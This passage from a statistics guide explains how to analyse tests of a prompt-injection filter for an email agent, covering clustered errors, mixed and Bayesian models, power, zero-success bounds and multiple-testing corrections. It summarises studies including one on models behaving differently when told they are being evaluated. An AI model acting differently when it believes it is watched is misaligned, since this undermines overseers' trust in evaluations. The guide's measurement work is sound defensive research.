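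Suppose that 30% of attacks succeed across the 560 pairs in AgentDojo's office-work suite, and that the correlations are again 0.1 for a shared task and 0.2 for a shared goal.

| Clusters used | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| None (independent pairs) | 1.9 |
| 40 user tasks | 2.9 |
| 14 attacker goals | 5.7 |
| Both | 6.2 |

Clustering only by user task would miss most of the uncertainty. Clustering by both user task and goal is only as reliable as the smaller set of clusters allows, so the evaluator should use a t distribution with 13 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of goals. In small samples, the formula for clustering by both can produce a negative variance. A cautious evaluator would then use the larger of the two variances calculated by clustering on task alone and on goal alone.

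To compare two arms, the evaluator applies the same formula to the difference between them on each pair. The evaluator can also use a bootstrap that draws user tasks and attacker goals separately and keeps every pair that combines a drawn task with a drawn goal. This bootstrap usually overstates the uncertainty somewhat.

### Models that describe the variation

A mixed model describes how families differ instead of only allowing for it. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains why defence testers use such models. Observations from the same day of a field trial resemble one another, but the testers want to draw conclusions about more than those few days. For the mail agent, the model could be

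$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_f + (\beta_1 + v_f)\,x$$

Here $p$ is the probability that an attack from family $f$ succeeds, and $x$ is 1 with the filter and 0 without it. $\beta_0$ sets the typical success rate without the filter, and $\beta_1$ is the filter's typical effect. The term $u_f$ makes attacks from family $f$ more or less likely to succeed than usual, and $v_f$ makes the filter more or less effective against them. The model treats $u_f$ and $v_f$ as draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. The company can add similar terms for scenarios and wordings.

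The simplest mixed model has $u_f$ but not $v_f$. It allows some families to be harder than others but assumes that the filter has the same effect on the log-odds scale in all of them. For the eight families, it would give an interval of roughly 12 to 23 points, almost the same as the naive one, so an analyst could report a mixed model with a term for each family and still make the original mistake.

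Mixed models also improve the estimates for single families through partial pooling, which moves each family's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the family's own data are noisy. If runs differ only by chance within a family, the random error in one family's reduction has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Partial pooling would then change family A's reduction from 40 to about 35 points, and family H's from −5 to about 0. The company would have little reason to believe that the filter makes family H more dangerous.

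These gains depend on a normal distribution describing the reductions reasonably well. The eight reductions fall into two groups, four between 25 and 40 points and four between −5 and 10. Perhaps the filter works on one type of trick but not another. A model with a single normal distribution would pull the estimates for both groups towards 17.5 points, a reduction that no family showed.

In NIST's comparison, mixed models gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on new questions of the same type. NIST says the model must be well specified, and notes that the method offers some ways to check this. Mixed models also estimate how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. Such estimates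 could help the mail company find a scenario that is unexpectedly hard because its mailbox is faulty.

### What Bayesian models add

A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same layers and adds priors, which are distributions describing how plausible different values were before the data came in. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present AISI's software for fitting these models. They argue that t-tests need about 20 to 30 observations per group, while partial pooling keeps estimates stable with fewer. The Bayesian approach requires more work and more choices from analysts, who have to state their priors, check that these imply sensible results, and confirm that the separate simulations used to fit the model all reached the same answer.

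When data are scarce, the priors can strongly influence the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues chose a prior under which the two domains would typically differ by only a few points, but they differed by 37. Each domain has enough questions for the data to outweigh the prior on its own score. However, an overall score for "domains in general" is estimated from only two domains, so the width of its interval depends heavily on the priors. The mail company should refit the model with wider and narrower priors and report how much the result changes.

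Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is harder to defend, because an evaluator could get a finding of equivalence by measuring one model imprecisely. For example, an attack might succeed 40% of the time against one model, with an interval of 20% to 60%, and 30% of the time against another, with an interval of 25% to 35%. The models would count as equivalent even though the attack's success rates against them may differ by 30 points.

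A Bayesian model can directly give the probability that the difference lies within a stated margin. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) does this for two classifiers tested on many datasets. For the mail filter, the same approach would give the probability that the reduction exceeds 5 points, which is closer to what the company wants to know than a p-value is.

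Choosing between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods matters less than using either properly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses non-Bayesian methods in its software, although it concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for Bayesian methods. It considers reporting no uncertainty a far greater risk than choosing either approach. For the mail company, the family averages seem the best primary analysis because they need the fewest assumptions. The company can then use a mixed or Bayesian model to explore where the filter works.

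### Families of different sizes

When all families have the same number of runs, averaging over runs and averaging over families give the same reduction. With unequal sizes they measure different quantities, because averaging over runs gives more weight to families with more runs. Suppose family A has 300 runs per arm and the other seven still have 60. The average over families is still 17.5 points, but the average over runs is 25, because family A has 300 of the 720 runs per arm.

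Miller's formulas average over questions, so larger clusters count more. Weighting by question also affects the result in HiBayES's example, where pooling all of Claude's answers gives about 78% because most of the questions were about reasoning. The simple average of the two domains is 65.5%.

Mixed models average on the log-odds scale, so the company also has to choose between reporting the effect for a family of typical difficulty and the average effect over families. For the eight families, the estimated success rates at typical difficulty are about 38% without the filter and 22% with it, a reduction of 16 points, while the average reduction over families is 17.5 points. To get the average over families from a mixed model, the company has to convert each family's prediction to a percentage before averaging.

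Extra runs in one family can make the overall result less precise. If $w_f$ is the weight of family $f$ and the weights add up to 1, the effective number of families is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_f w_f^2}$$

This is 8 with equal weights, but 4.5 when family A has 300 runs and weights are proportional to runs. The standard error then rises from 6.05 to about 7.9 points, even though each arm has 240 more runs.

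Equal weights suit a claim about a new kind of trick, since each family is one example of a trick. If the company wants to know how many attacks the filter would stop in its customers' mail, it should weight each family by how common its trick is in that mail. Fake invoices might then deserve a large weight, but because of their share of real attacks, not the number of runs the evaluators made. The plan should state the weights, because in this example choosing them afterwards could move the result by 7.5 points.

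## How many scenarios are enough, and what if no attack succeeds?

The company has to decide how many families to write before it knows how much the filter's effect varies between them. In the eight-family example, the reductions had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the 20 held-out families vary as much, the smallest true reduction that the experiment can detect with 80% power is roughly

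$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = 2.80 \times \frac{17}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 10.6 \text{ points}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reductions and $k$ the number of families. A measured reduction must be 1.96 standard errors above zero to be significant. The true reduction has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because a measurement falls short of the truth by more than that only 20% of the time. Allowing for the small number of families with the t distribution raises the result to 11.2 points, about twice the 5-point reduction that would justify the filter's cost.

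To detect a reduction of 5 points, the company would need about 93 families. If the standard deviation were 10 points, as assumed for the 20 families so far, it would need 34. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times the sample, and the same rule holds for repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that an agent needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

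Detecting a reduction is much easier than showing that it exceeds a minimum. If the filter truly lowers the rate by 6 points, it exceeds the 5-point minimum by only 1 point. Even with a standard deviation of 10, the company would need almost 800 families to detect that margin with 80% power. It should probably plan only to show that the filter helps, and report the interval.

The equation adapts one that Miller gives for independent questions. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, so Miller advises that new tests have at least 1,000. The example's variance contains the arithmetic slip mentioned earlier, and correcting it lowers the 969 to about 730.

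The company can estimate $s$ from its 10 development families, but only roughly. If their reductions have a standard deviation of 17 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 12 to 31. The number of families needed could therefore be anywhere from about half the planned number to more than three times that number.

### Twice the runs or twice the families

Part of the 17 points comes from the limited number of runs in each family. Suppose the filter's true effect varies between families with a standard deviation of 15.5 points, and chance variation within each family adds an error of 7 points. Together they give 17, because $15.5^2 + 7^2 \approx 17^2$. More runs per family reduce only the 7-point error.

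| Design | Runs per arm | Smallest detectable reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 families, 60 runs each | 1,200 | 11.2 |
| 20 families, 120 runs each | 2,400 | 10.8 |
| 40 families, 30 runs each | 1,200 | 8.4 |
| 40 families, 60 runs each | 2,400 | 7.7 |

Doubling the runs gains less than half a point, while doubling the families gains 3.5 points. Repeating runs helps more when an evaluator starts with a single run. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 independent questions, increasing the answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

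The same pattern appears in real results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, had a small mathematics model solve school problems generated from templates. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates and one problem from each, and 9.2 points with 10 templates and 10 problems from each. The intra-cluster correlation was about 0.74, so increasing the problems per template from 5 to 10 would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

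The contrast between 2.7 and 9.2 somewhat exaggerates the benefit for a claim about new templates. A draw of 100 templates covers much of Qiu's collection, so its score is bound to be close to that of the whole collection. The usual design-effect formula, which assumes an unlimited supply of templates, predicts a ratio of 2.8 instead of the measured 3.5.

Clustering matters less in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. That loss is tolerable if setting up each project is expensive.

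Repeated runs on one task can answer questions about that task. For the task in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, it would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per agent to distinguish between agents using the same model. But even 113 runs on that task wouldn't show which agent is better at programming in general.

### How many runs per family are worth paying for?

Writing a family usually costs more than running it. Let $c_f$ be the cost of a family, $c_r$ the cost of a run, and $m$ the number of runs per family. For one arm, the total cost is $k(c_f + mc_r)$, and the variance of the success rate, rearranged from the earlier formula, is

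$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Multiplying cost by variance cancels $k$, so the best $m$ is the same for every budget. It is the one that minimises

$$(c_f + mc_r)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Only two terms of this product change with $m$. One is $mc_r\rho$, which grows, and the other is $c_f(1-\rho)/m$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

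$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_r} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

At $500 per family, $1 per run and $\rho = 0.3$, the best number of runs per family is $\sqrt{500 \times 0.7/0.3}$, or about 34. The company doesn't need to hit this number exactly. With 20 or 60 runs, the same precision costs about 2% more, but it costs 30% more with 5 runs and 76% more with 500. If each run cost $50, perhaps because an agent works for hours, about 5 runs per family would be best.

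For a comparison of two arms, the variation that matters is in the reductions, and each additional pair of runs costs $2. With the 15.5 and 7 points assumed above, the best number of runs per arm is about 55, close to the company's planned 60. The company should still spread these runs over several scenarios and wordings.

The rule needs a value for $\rho$, and a small pilot may give an inaccurate one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that a few tasks may not cover the full range of difficulty. Qiu used pilots to predict how much the standard deviation would increase if the problems were concentrated on 10 templates. In most cases, the predictions erred by between −38% and +20% when the pilot was based on 6 original questions, and by between −11% and +16% when it was based on 15. If other systems have already taken the same test, their results can replace a pilot. On SWE-bench,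 the published results of three earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one.

### What goes wrong with few families

Standard errors clustered by family tend to be too small when there are few families. The formula measures how far families lie from their own average, which is usually closer to them than the true average is because it is calculated from them. Using 1.96 instead of the t multiplier narrows the interval further. The combined effect is easy to calculate when families are equally large and their reductions follow a bell curve.

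| Families | False positives with uncorrected standard errors and 1.96 | Correct t multiplier | Smallest possible sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4.30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 15% | 2.78 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 13% | 2.57 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.26 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.09 | 0.000002 |

The last column comes from counting sign combinations. Five families have $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations, and even if the filter helps in all five, two of them (all plus and all minus) are as extreme as the data. The p-value is then 2/32, or 0.0625, so a sign-flip test with five families cannot be significant at the 5% level. With six families it can, but only if all six reductions have the same sign.

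The cluster bootstrap is unstable with few families because a single family can dominate a resample. With five families, a given family is missing from about a third of resamples and appears at least twice in about a quarter. In Qiu's tests, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the correct score 85% of the time with 10 templates. On SWE-bench, they contained it 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. A bootstrap with one project draws that project every time, so it can't show how much projects differ.

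An evaluator with six families of ten scenarios each may be clustering too finely if they treat the 60 scenarios as the clusters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that clustering at too fine a level causes many false positives, and that the problem gets worse as the clusters grow. They describe a cautious rule of clustering at whichever level gives the largest standard error. This can make intervals longer than necessary, but in a security test that is usually less harmful than making them too short.

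### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is the t distribution, used earlier for the eight families, but the interval may be too wide to be useful. With three families and a standard deviation of 17 points, the interval extends 42 points on either side of the mean. The calculation also assumes that the family results follow a bell curve, which the evaluator can hardly check with only three.

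MacKinnon and colleagues recommend routinely using the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every family in every repetition. In its usual form, it fits a model in which the filter has no effect, randomly flips the signs of each family's deviations from that model, and recalculates the test statistic. For a plain average of family reductions, this gives the same p-value as the sign-flip test, which can't be below 0.0625 with five families. The bootstrap is more useful in regressions with unequal families or additional variables, where the ordinary sign-flip test doesn't directly apply.

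Exact tests such as the sign-flip test don't assume a bell curve, but they often have little power. A Bayesian hierarchical model can give narrower intervals because its priors supply information about how much families usually differ. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with clusters of related questions. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. However, they generated the main data from the same distributions that the model used as priors, which favours the model. When they varied the data, the Bayesian intervals generally remained at least as reliable as the usual ones. Even so, with five families a prior can still determine the result.

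An evaluator can also borrow $\rho$ from earlier results and multiply the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's tests, the corrected 95% intervals for single attempts contained the correct score 93% to 98% of the time, even when the problems came from very few sources. For the chance of success within 16 attempts, coverage fell as low as 76%, so a security team that reports success within $k$ attempts can't assume that the correction works.

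### Twenty requests and 840 responses

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt is framed as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 requests in two wordings and presented each as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a standalone request. They collected seven responses to every version, or 840 per model, but these came from only 20 independent requests.

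They compared the base version of the open model OLMo-3 with the version trained to follow instructions, to test whether this training changed the effect of mentioning an evaluation. With standard errors clustered by request, the p-value for this interaction was 0.050 for refusals and 0.025 for harmful compliance. With a cluster bootstrap, the p-values were 0.062 and 0.18.

The change for refusals is roughly what one would expect with so few requests, since replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution gives about 0.065. The larger change for harmful compliance has to do with its rarity. The instruction-trained model complied harmfully only 48 times, and 29 of these responses were to a single request, which is missing from about 36% of bootstrap draws. In 26 of 1,000 draws, the statistical model couldn't be fitted.

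Burnat and Davidson keep p = 0.025 as their main result for harmful compliance. They point out that the estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the usable bootstrap draws, and that a few draws with almost no harmful responses distorted the bootstrap. This is a fair criticism of the bootstrap's p = 0.18, but 0.025 isn't a reliable measure of the strength of the evidence either. It depends on 20 clusters and a rare outcome, and it would be about 0.036 with a t distribution. The direction of the effect still seems fairly credible.

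Burnat and Davidson also fitted a Bayesian model, which gave an interval for refusals of 0.39 to 0.94 on the log-odds scale, narrower than the roughly 0.00 to 0.96 implied by the clustered standard error. The Bayesian model assumed that the framing had the same effect on every request, a simplification that also led a mixed model to understate uncertainty in the eight-family example. They warn that their approximation understates the probability of extreme values.

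They call the study a pilot and plan a full one with 480 requests. They forecast that this will give enough power for every main comparison except one, the 4-point difference in refusals between evaluation and live use, which would need 884 pairs of responses. But each request provides 14 pairs for this comparison, so 480 requests would provide more information than 884 independent pairs if the correlation between pairs from one request is below about 0.5. A bigger weakness is that the forecast uses the effects measured in the pilot, which may be far from the true ones. Basing the plan on the smallest difference worth knowing about would avoid this.

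### Six fraudulent investments

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether seven models give weaker fraud warnings to an investor who is already enthusiastic. The experiment had 3,360 conversations but only 12 investment scenarios, six of them high-risk. These six formed three bands of two, with returns ranging from mathematically impossible to merely implausible.

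Powdthavee had registered the hypothesis that pressure from the investor would weaken warnings more when the signs of fraud were subtler. The registered model was meant to estimate how much scenarios vary within a band, but two scenarios per band were too few for this. Powdthavee disclosed the problem and instead used a regression with standard errors clustered by band, which gave three clusters.

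For enthusiastic investors, the one-sided p-value for the trend was 0.051. This appears to be based on a normal distribution, and a t distribution with two degrees of freedom would give about 0.12. Powdthavee's conclusion that the data don't support the hypothesis therefore stands. But the reported intervals, which extend only about 0.04 points either way on a five-point scale, understate the uncertainty too much to be evidence that the trend is close to zero. Fitting the registered model to invented data for six scenarios would have revealed the problem before the first conversation.

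### Zero successes

Suppose the company improves the filter, writes 20 new families, and no attack succeeds in 1,200 runs. If the success rate per run is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success is $(1-p)^{1200}$. The highest rate still compatible with the data at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1200} \approx 0.25\%$$

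Statisticians know the shortcut $3/n$ as the rule of three, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. The same calculation for 20 independent families gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%$$

Each bound supports a different claim.

| What the bound covers | Independent units | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate in new runs of these 240 prompts | 1,200 runs | 0.25% |
| Share of new scenarios in these 20 families that would show a success in 20 runs | 60 scenarios | 4.9% |
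| Share of new, similar families that would show a success in 60 runs | 20 families | 14% |

The 14% limits the share of vulnerable families, not the share of successful runs, and a family counts as vulnerable if even one of its 60 runs succeeds. The average success rate per run on new families could reach 14% only in the worst case, where every attack works in the vulnerable families and none works elsewhere. If the company assumed that the families' rates follow a beta distribution with $\rho = 0.3$, the upper bound on that average would be about 1.8%. It would have to take $\rho$ from other data, though, because a test without successes contains no information about how much families differ.

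If an attack succeeds 1% of the time in a family, there is a 55% chance that it fails in all 60 runs. The company therefore can't rule out that as many as 31% of similar families have a 1% success rate. More runs per family would reveal more of these families, but they wouldn't lower the 14% bound. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 families without a success, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. All these bounds apply only to the attack the company tested.

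In Powdthavee's experiment, the models endorsed none of the fraudulent investments in their first answers, whereas people in the same role endorsed 13% to 14%. Zero endorsements in 1,680 conversations suggests an upper bound of 0.18% on the endorsement rate. But those conversations covered only six scenarios, so the upper bound on the share of similar frauds that at least one model would endorse in such a test is 39%.

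A bootstrap can't produce any of these bounds. Every family it draws contains only failures, so every recomputed rate is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. The textbook formula and the clustered standard error have the same problem. In the textbook formula, for example, $\sqrt{0 \times 1/n}$ is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples of independent results. For 0 of 20 families, both give an upper limit of about 16%, and the more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval gives 17%. These are slightly higher than the one-sided limit of 14% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit, so the company should state in its plan whether it will report a one-sided or two-sided limit.

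## How should many comparisons be corrected?

So far the mail company has compared one filter with no filter on one main outcome. Suppose it instead tests two filters on three models against three attack programs, and counts successes both with and without concealment. It then makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 comparisons with the unfiltered agent. Breaking each one down by five attacker goals adds 180 more. If the filters do nothing, about 11 of the 216 comparisons (5%) will still have a p-value below 0.05.

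The chance of at least one false positive in $m$ independent tests at a significance level of $\alpha$ is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$. At the usual 5% level, this is 64% for 20 tests, as calculated earlier, and 84% for 36. Half of these false positives would make a useless filter look harmful, so the chance that at least one of 20 tests shows a false benefit is only about 40%.

### Two error rates

Statisticians call a set of tests that they correct together a test family, which has nothing to do with the scenario families. If $V$ is the number of false positives in a test family and $R$ the number of effects the evaluators declare, the two common error rates are

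$$\text{FWER} = P(V > 0) \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of false positives among the declared effects, with the share set to zero when no effects are declared.

The family-wise error rate suits a deployment claim. If the company announces that its filter protects three models, and customers rely on each part of the announcement, even one false part is a failure. When the company is searching for weak points, the false discovery rate is a better fit. Suppose it tests 200 combinations of trick and attacker goal and flags 40 where the filter seems to make things worse. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about two of the 40 would typically be false alarms. Retesting all 40 on new scenarios takes little work, whereas a stricter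 rule might have missed half of the real weak points.

Neither rate is the probability that a particular finding is wrong. Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing* that if no true effects exist, every effect the evaluators declare is false, even if they rarely declare one.

### Three procedures

The Bonferroni procedure is the simplest way to control the family-wise rate.

1. Divide $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$.
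2. Declare an effect wherever the p-value is at most $\alpha/m$.

Each test of a nonexistent effect then has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the chance of any false positive among the $m$ tests is at most $\alpha$. This holds however the tests depend on one another.

Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold as it goes.

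1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the next with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and declare effects only for those before it.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, controls the false discovery rate.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $i\alpha/m$.
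3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. Declare an effect for that test and for every test with a smaller p-value, including any that missed their own thresholds.

Suppose the company makes five comparisons and uses a level of 5%. Bold thresholds mark the effects that each procedure declares.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
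|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | **0.010** | **0.010** | **0.010** |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | **0.0125** | **0.020** |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | **0.030** |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | **0.040** |
| 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Effects declared | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Holm stops at 0.020 because it is above the threshold of 0.0167. Benjamini–Hochberg can start from the largest p-value, at the bottom of the table. That value, 0.20, fails, but the next one up, 0.030, passes, so the four smallest p-values are all significant.

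Holm's procedure controls the family-wise rate even though its thresholds are looser than Bonferroni's. Suppose $N$ of the $m$ effects don't exist. The chance that any of their p-values is at or below $\alpha/N$ is at most $\alpha$. Before its first mistake, Holm has declared only real effects. There are $m-N$ of these, so its threshold is still at most $\alpha/N$. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most $\alpha$. Holm declares every effect that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so it is the better default for tests. In Hemerik's regression of house prices, however, which had 279 tests, both procedures declared the same 36 effects. Bonferroni remains convenient for confidence intervals, since the company can compute each of five intervals at 99% instead of 95%.

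Benjamini–Hochberg is proven to work for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but not for every kind of dependence. It is also easier to manipulate than Holm. Suppose a doubtful result has a p-value of 0.04 and the only other test has 0.50, so neither passes. The company could add eight comparisons with obvious answers, such as whether a strong attack beats a blank message. The doubtful result would then rank ninth of ten, and its threshold would rise from 0.025 to 0.045, so it would pass. Under Holm, its threshold would stay at 0.025.

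Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix an invalid p-value. In the eight-family example, treating the runs as independent gave a p-value below one in 100 million. A Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons would still leave it below one in a million, whereas the valid tests gave 0.02 to 0.05 before any correction.

### Tests that tend to err together

Bonferroni and Holm use only the p-values, so they have to allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. If the company tests five versions of the same filter on the same families, the versions will mostly block the same messages, and a lucky draw of families will make all five look better than they are. The five tests then give far fewer than five independent chances of a false positive.

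Romano and Wolf proposed a procedure in 2005 that estimates this dependence with a bootstrap. With the cluster bootstrap, it works as follows.

1. For each comparison, divide the estimated reduction by its standard error and ignore the sign.
2. Draw whole families with replacement, using the same draw for every comparison.
3. For each comparison, subtract the original estimate from the new one and divide by the new standard error. This measures how far the result strays by chance alone.
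4. Record only the largest of these values, again ignoring signs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for instance 10,000. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
6. Declare an effect for every comparison whose value from step 1 exceeds the threshold. Remove those comparisons, recompute the threshold from the rest, and continue until no further comparison passes.

If the tests are closely related, the largest of five values is seldom much larger than any one of them, so the threshold falls. For five tests with many families and results that follow a bell curve, the first threshold is roughly:

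| Correlation between the tests | Threshold from the largest value | First threshold under Holm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | 2.51 | 2.58 |
| 0.9 | 2.27 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.58 |

The benefit is small unless the correlation is high, but it can be considerable with many related tests. In Hemerik's analysis of data on riboflavin production, a procedure of this kind yielded 74 significant effects, compared with 53 for Holm. If each comparison requires a model that is slow to fit, *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings* recommends a faster bootstrap that perturbs the results of one fit with random numbers instead of refitting the model for every draw.

 

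Both versions, as the same 2018 paper notes, are less conservative than Bonferroni or Holm because they take the dependence into account.

With only 20 families, a sign-flip version is safer than the bootstrap. The company flips the signs of all a family's reductions together, recomputes every comparison, and records the largest value.

The bootstrap threshold also yields joint confidence intervals. Each one extends the threshold times the standard error on either side of its estimate, and in 95% of experiments all of them contain their true values. *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap* (2022) explains that these intervals stay valid even if researchers choose which result to report after seeing the data. If they choose the largest estimate, it is still likely to be too high, as with the best of the ten filter versions. The paper describes a remedy, which is to subtract a multiple of each estimate's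 standard error before picking the largest.

### Which tests belong together?

The company has to choose its test families before it sees the data, because it could otherwise leave out tests to make the correction less strict. A sensible rule is to put two tests in the same family if a positive result on either would lead to the same claim. If the company would announce "our filter works" after a success on any of three models, the three tests belong together, even if the announcement mentions only one model. If it decides separately for each model whether to switch the filter on, correcting each decision separately is defensible, but the company then can't claim 95% confidence that all its decisions are right.

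Ordered testing avoids smaller thresholds. The company ranks its hypotheses in the plan, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Any hypotheses further down the list are exploratory. A false positive can occur only if the first nonexistent effect on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. With the five p-values above, the company would declare four effects if it had ranked the hypothesis with the p-value of 0.20 last, and none if it had ranked that hypothesis first. The method therefore works best when one question clearly matters most. The company might test the attack success rate first, then success with concealment, and then a new attack program.

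A claim that requires every one of several tests to pass needs no correction across them. Suppose the company will release the filter only if it lowers the attack success rate and reduces usefulness by at most 3 points. If the filter does lower the attack success rate but reduces usefulness by more than 3 points, the company makes a false claim only when the usefulness test passes by mistake. That happens at most 5% of the time, and requiring the security test to pass as well can't raise that chance. In the earlier examples, the reduction in attacks was significant (p = 0.015), but the interval for usefulness included a loss of 3.5 points, so the joint claim fails.

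Requiring both tests to pass lowers power. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a good filter and the tests are independent, a good filter passes both only 64% of the time. The exemption from correction covers only the joint claim. A company that would advertise either "more secure" or "just as useful", depending on which test passed, has to correct for two tests.

### The case against routine correction

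The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in a 1990 article that researchers don't need to adjust for multiple comparisons. Corrections assume that chance explains everything in the data, which Rothman considered a poor premise for studying a world full of real relationships. They also reduce false positives but cause researchers to miss more real effects, including important ones. And they make the assessment of each result depend on how many other comparisons researchers make, though evidence that a filter blocks fake invoices doesn't obviously become weaker because the company also tested it on calendar invitations.

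Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. A comparison with 80% power on its own has about 59% after a Bonferroni correction for five tests and 41% after a correction for 20. In a search for weak points, each missed effect may be a vulnerability that an attacker finds later.

The objection about chance is weaker, because Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate however many effects are real, as shown above for Holm. Selection is the better reason to correct, because a reader who sees only the best of 20 results is seeing one selected partly by chance. A reader who sees all 20 with their intervals can judge each on its merits. Hemerik warns that large-scale uncorrected testing would flood companies, institutions and the scientific literature with false discoveries.

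Rothman's position therefore seems right for exploratory work that reports every result, but wrong for a release decision that any one of several tests could trigger. The company can support both uses by publishing corrected results for its main claims, along with every uncorrected p-value and the number of tests.

### Corrections in three recent studies

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) studied how the interface between an agent and its tools affects reliability. Wang ran three models on matched tasks and changed only the interface. In one test, a tool carried out an action but its reply got lost, so the agent might repeat the action. An interface designed for such failures lowered the rate of duplicate actions by 57 points.

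Wang fixed the analysis plan before inspecting the combined results but did not register it publicly. Wang corrected the seven primary comparisons with Holm and the secondary comparisons, which covered single models, with Benjamini–Hochberg. All seven primary comparisons passed, each with a corrected p-value of 0.0007. That value mainly reflects the number of random combinations used in the sign-flip test. With 10,000 combinations, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, and multiplying by seven for the correction gives 0.0007.

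The unit of the test matters more. Wang's intervals treat tasks as clusters, but the paper describes the sign-flip test only in terms of pairs, with 72 or 144 per comparison. One of the secondary analyses had eight task clusters. If the primary comparisons rest on equally few tasks, flipping whole tasks couldn't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.0078. That is above Holm's first threshold of 0.0071, so some of the seven results might not survive. A significant average also doesn't mean that every model benefits. Letting agents verify the outcome of their actions reduced incorrect final reports by 28 points overall, but by 35 points for Qwen, 48 for DeepSeek and 0 for GPT.

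Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, measured token use instead of security, but included more kinds of tests. Three models reviewed and fixed 465 proposed code changes, and the researchers tested whether code with a better quality score needed fewer tokens. Their pre-registered joint criterion required the estimates for all three models to show lower token use for better code, and at least two of the three 95% intervals to exclude zero. They did not correct this criterion for multiple comparisons because, they argued, it already requires replication across models.

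That is justified for the claim that quality matters for at least one model. If it mattered for none, each interval would lie entirely on the favourable side of zero 2.5% of the time, and the chance that two or more did so would be at most 3.75%, however strongly the models' results were correlated. The criterion is too weak for a claim about all three models, because if quality mattered for only two, the third estimate would still fall on the favourable side half the time. However, all three intervals excluded zero, which supports that claim too.

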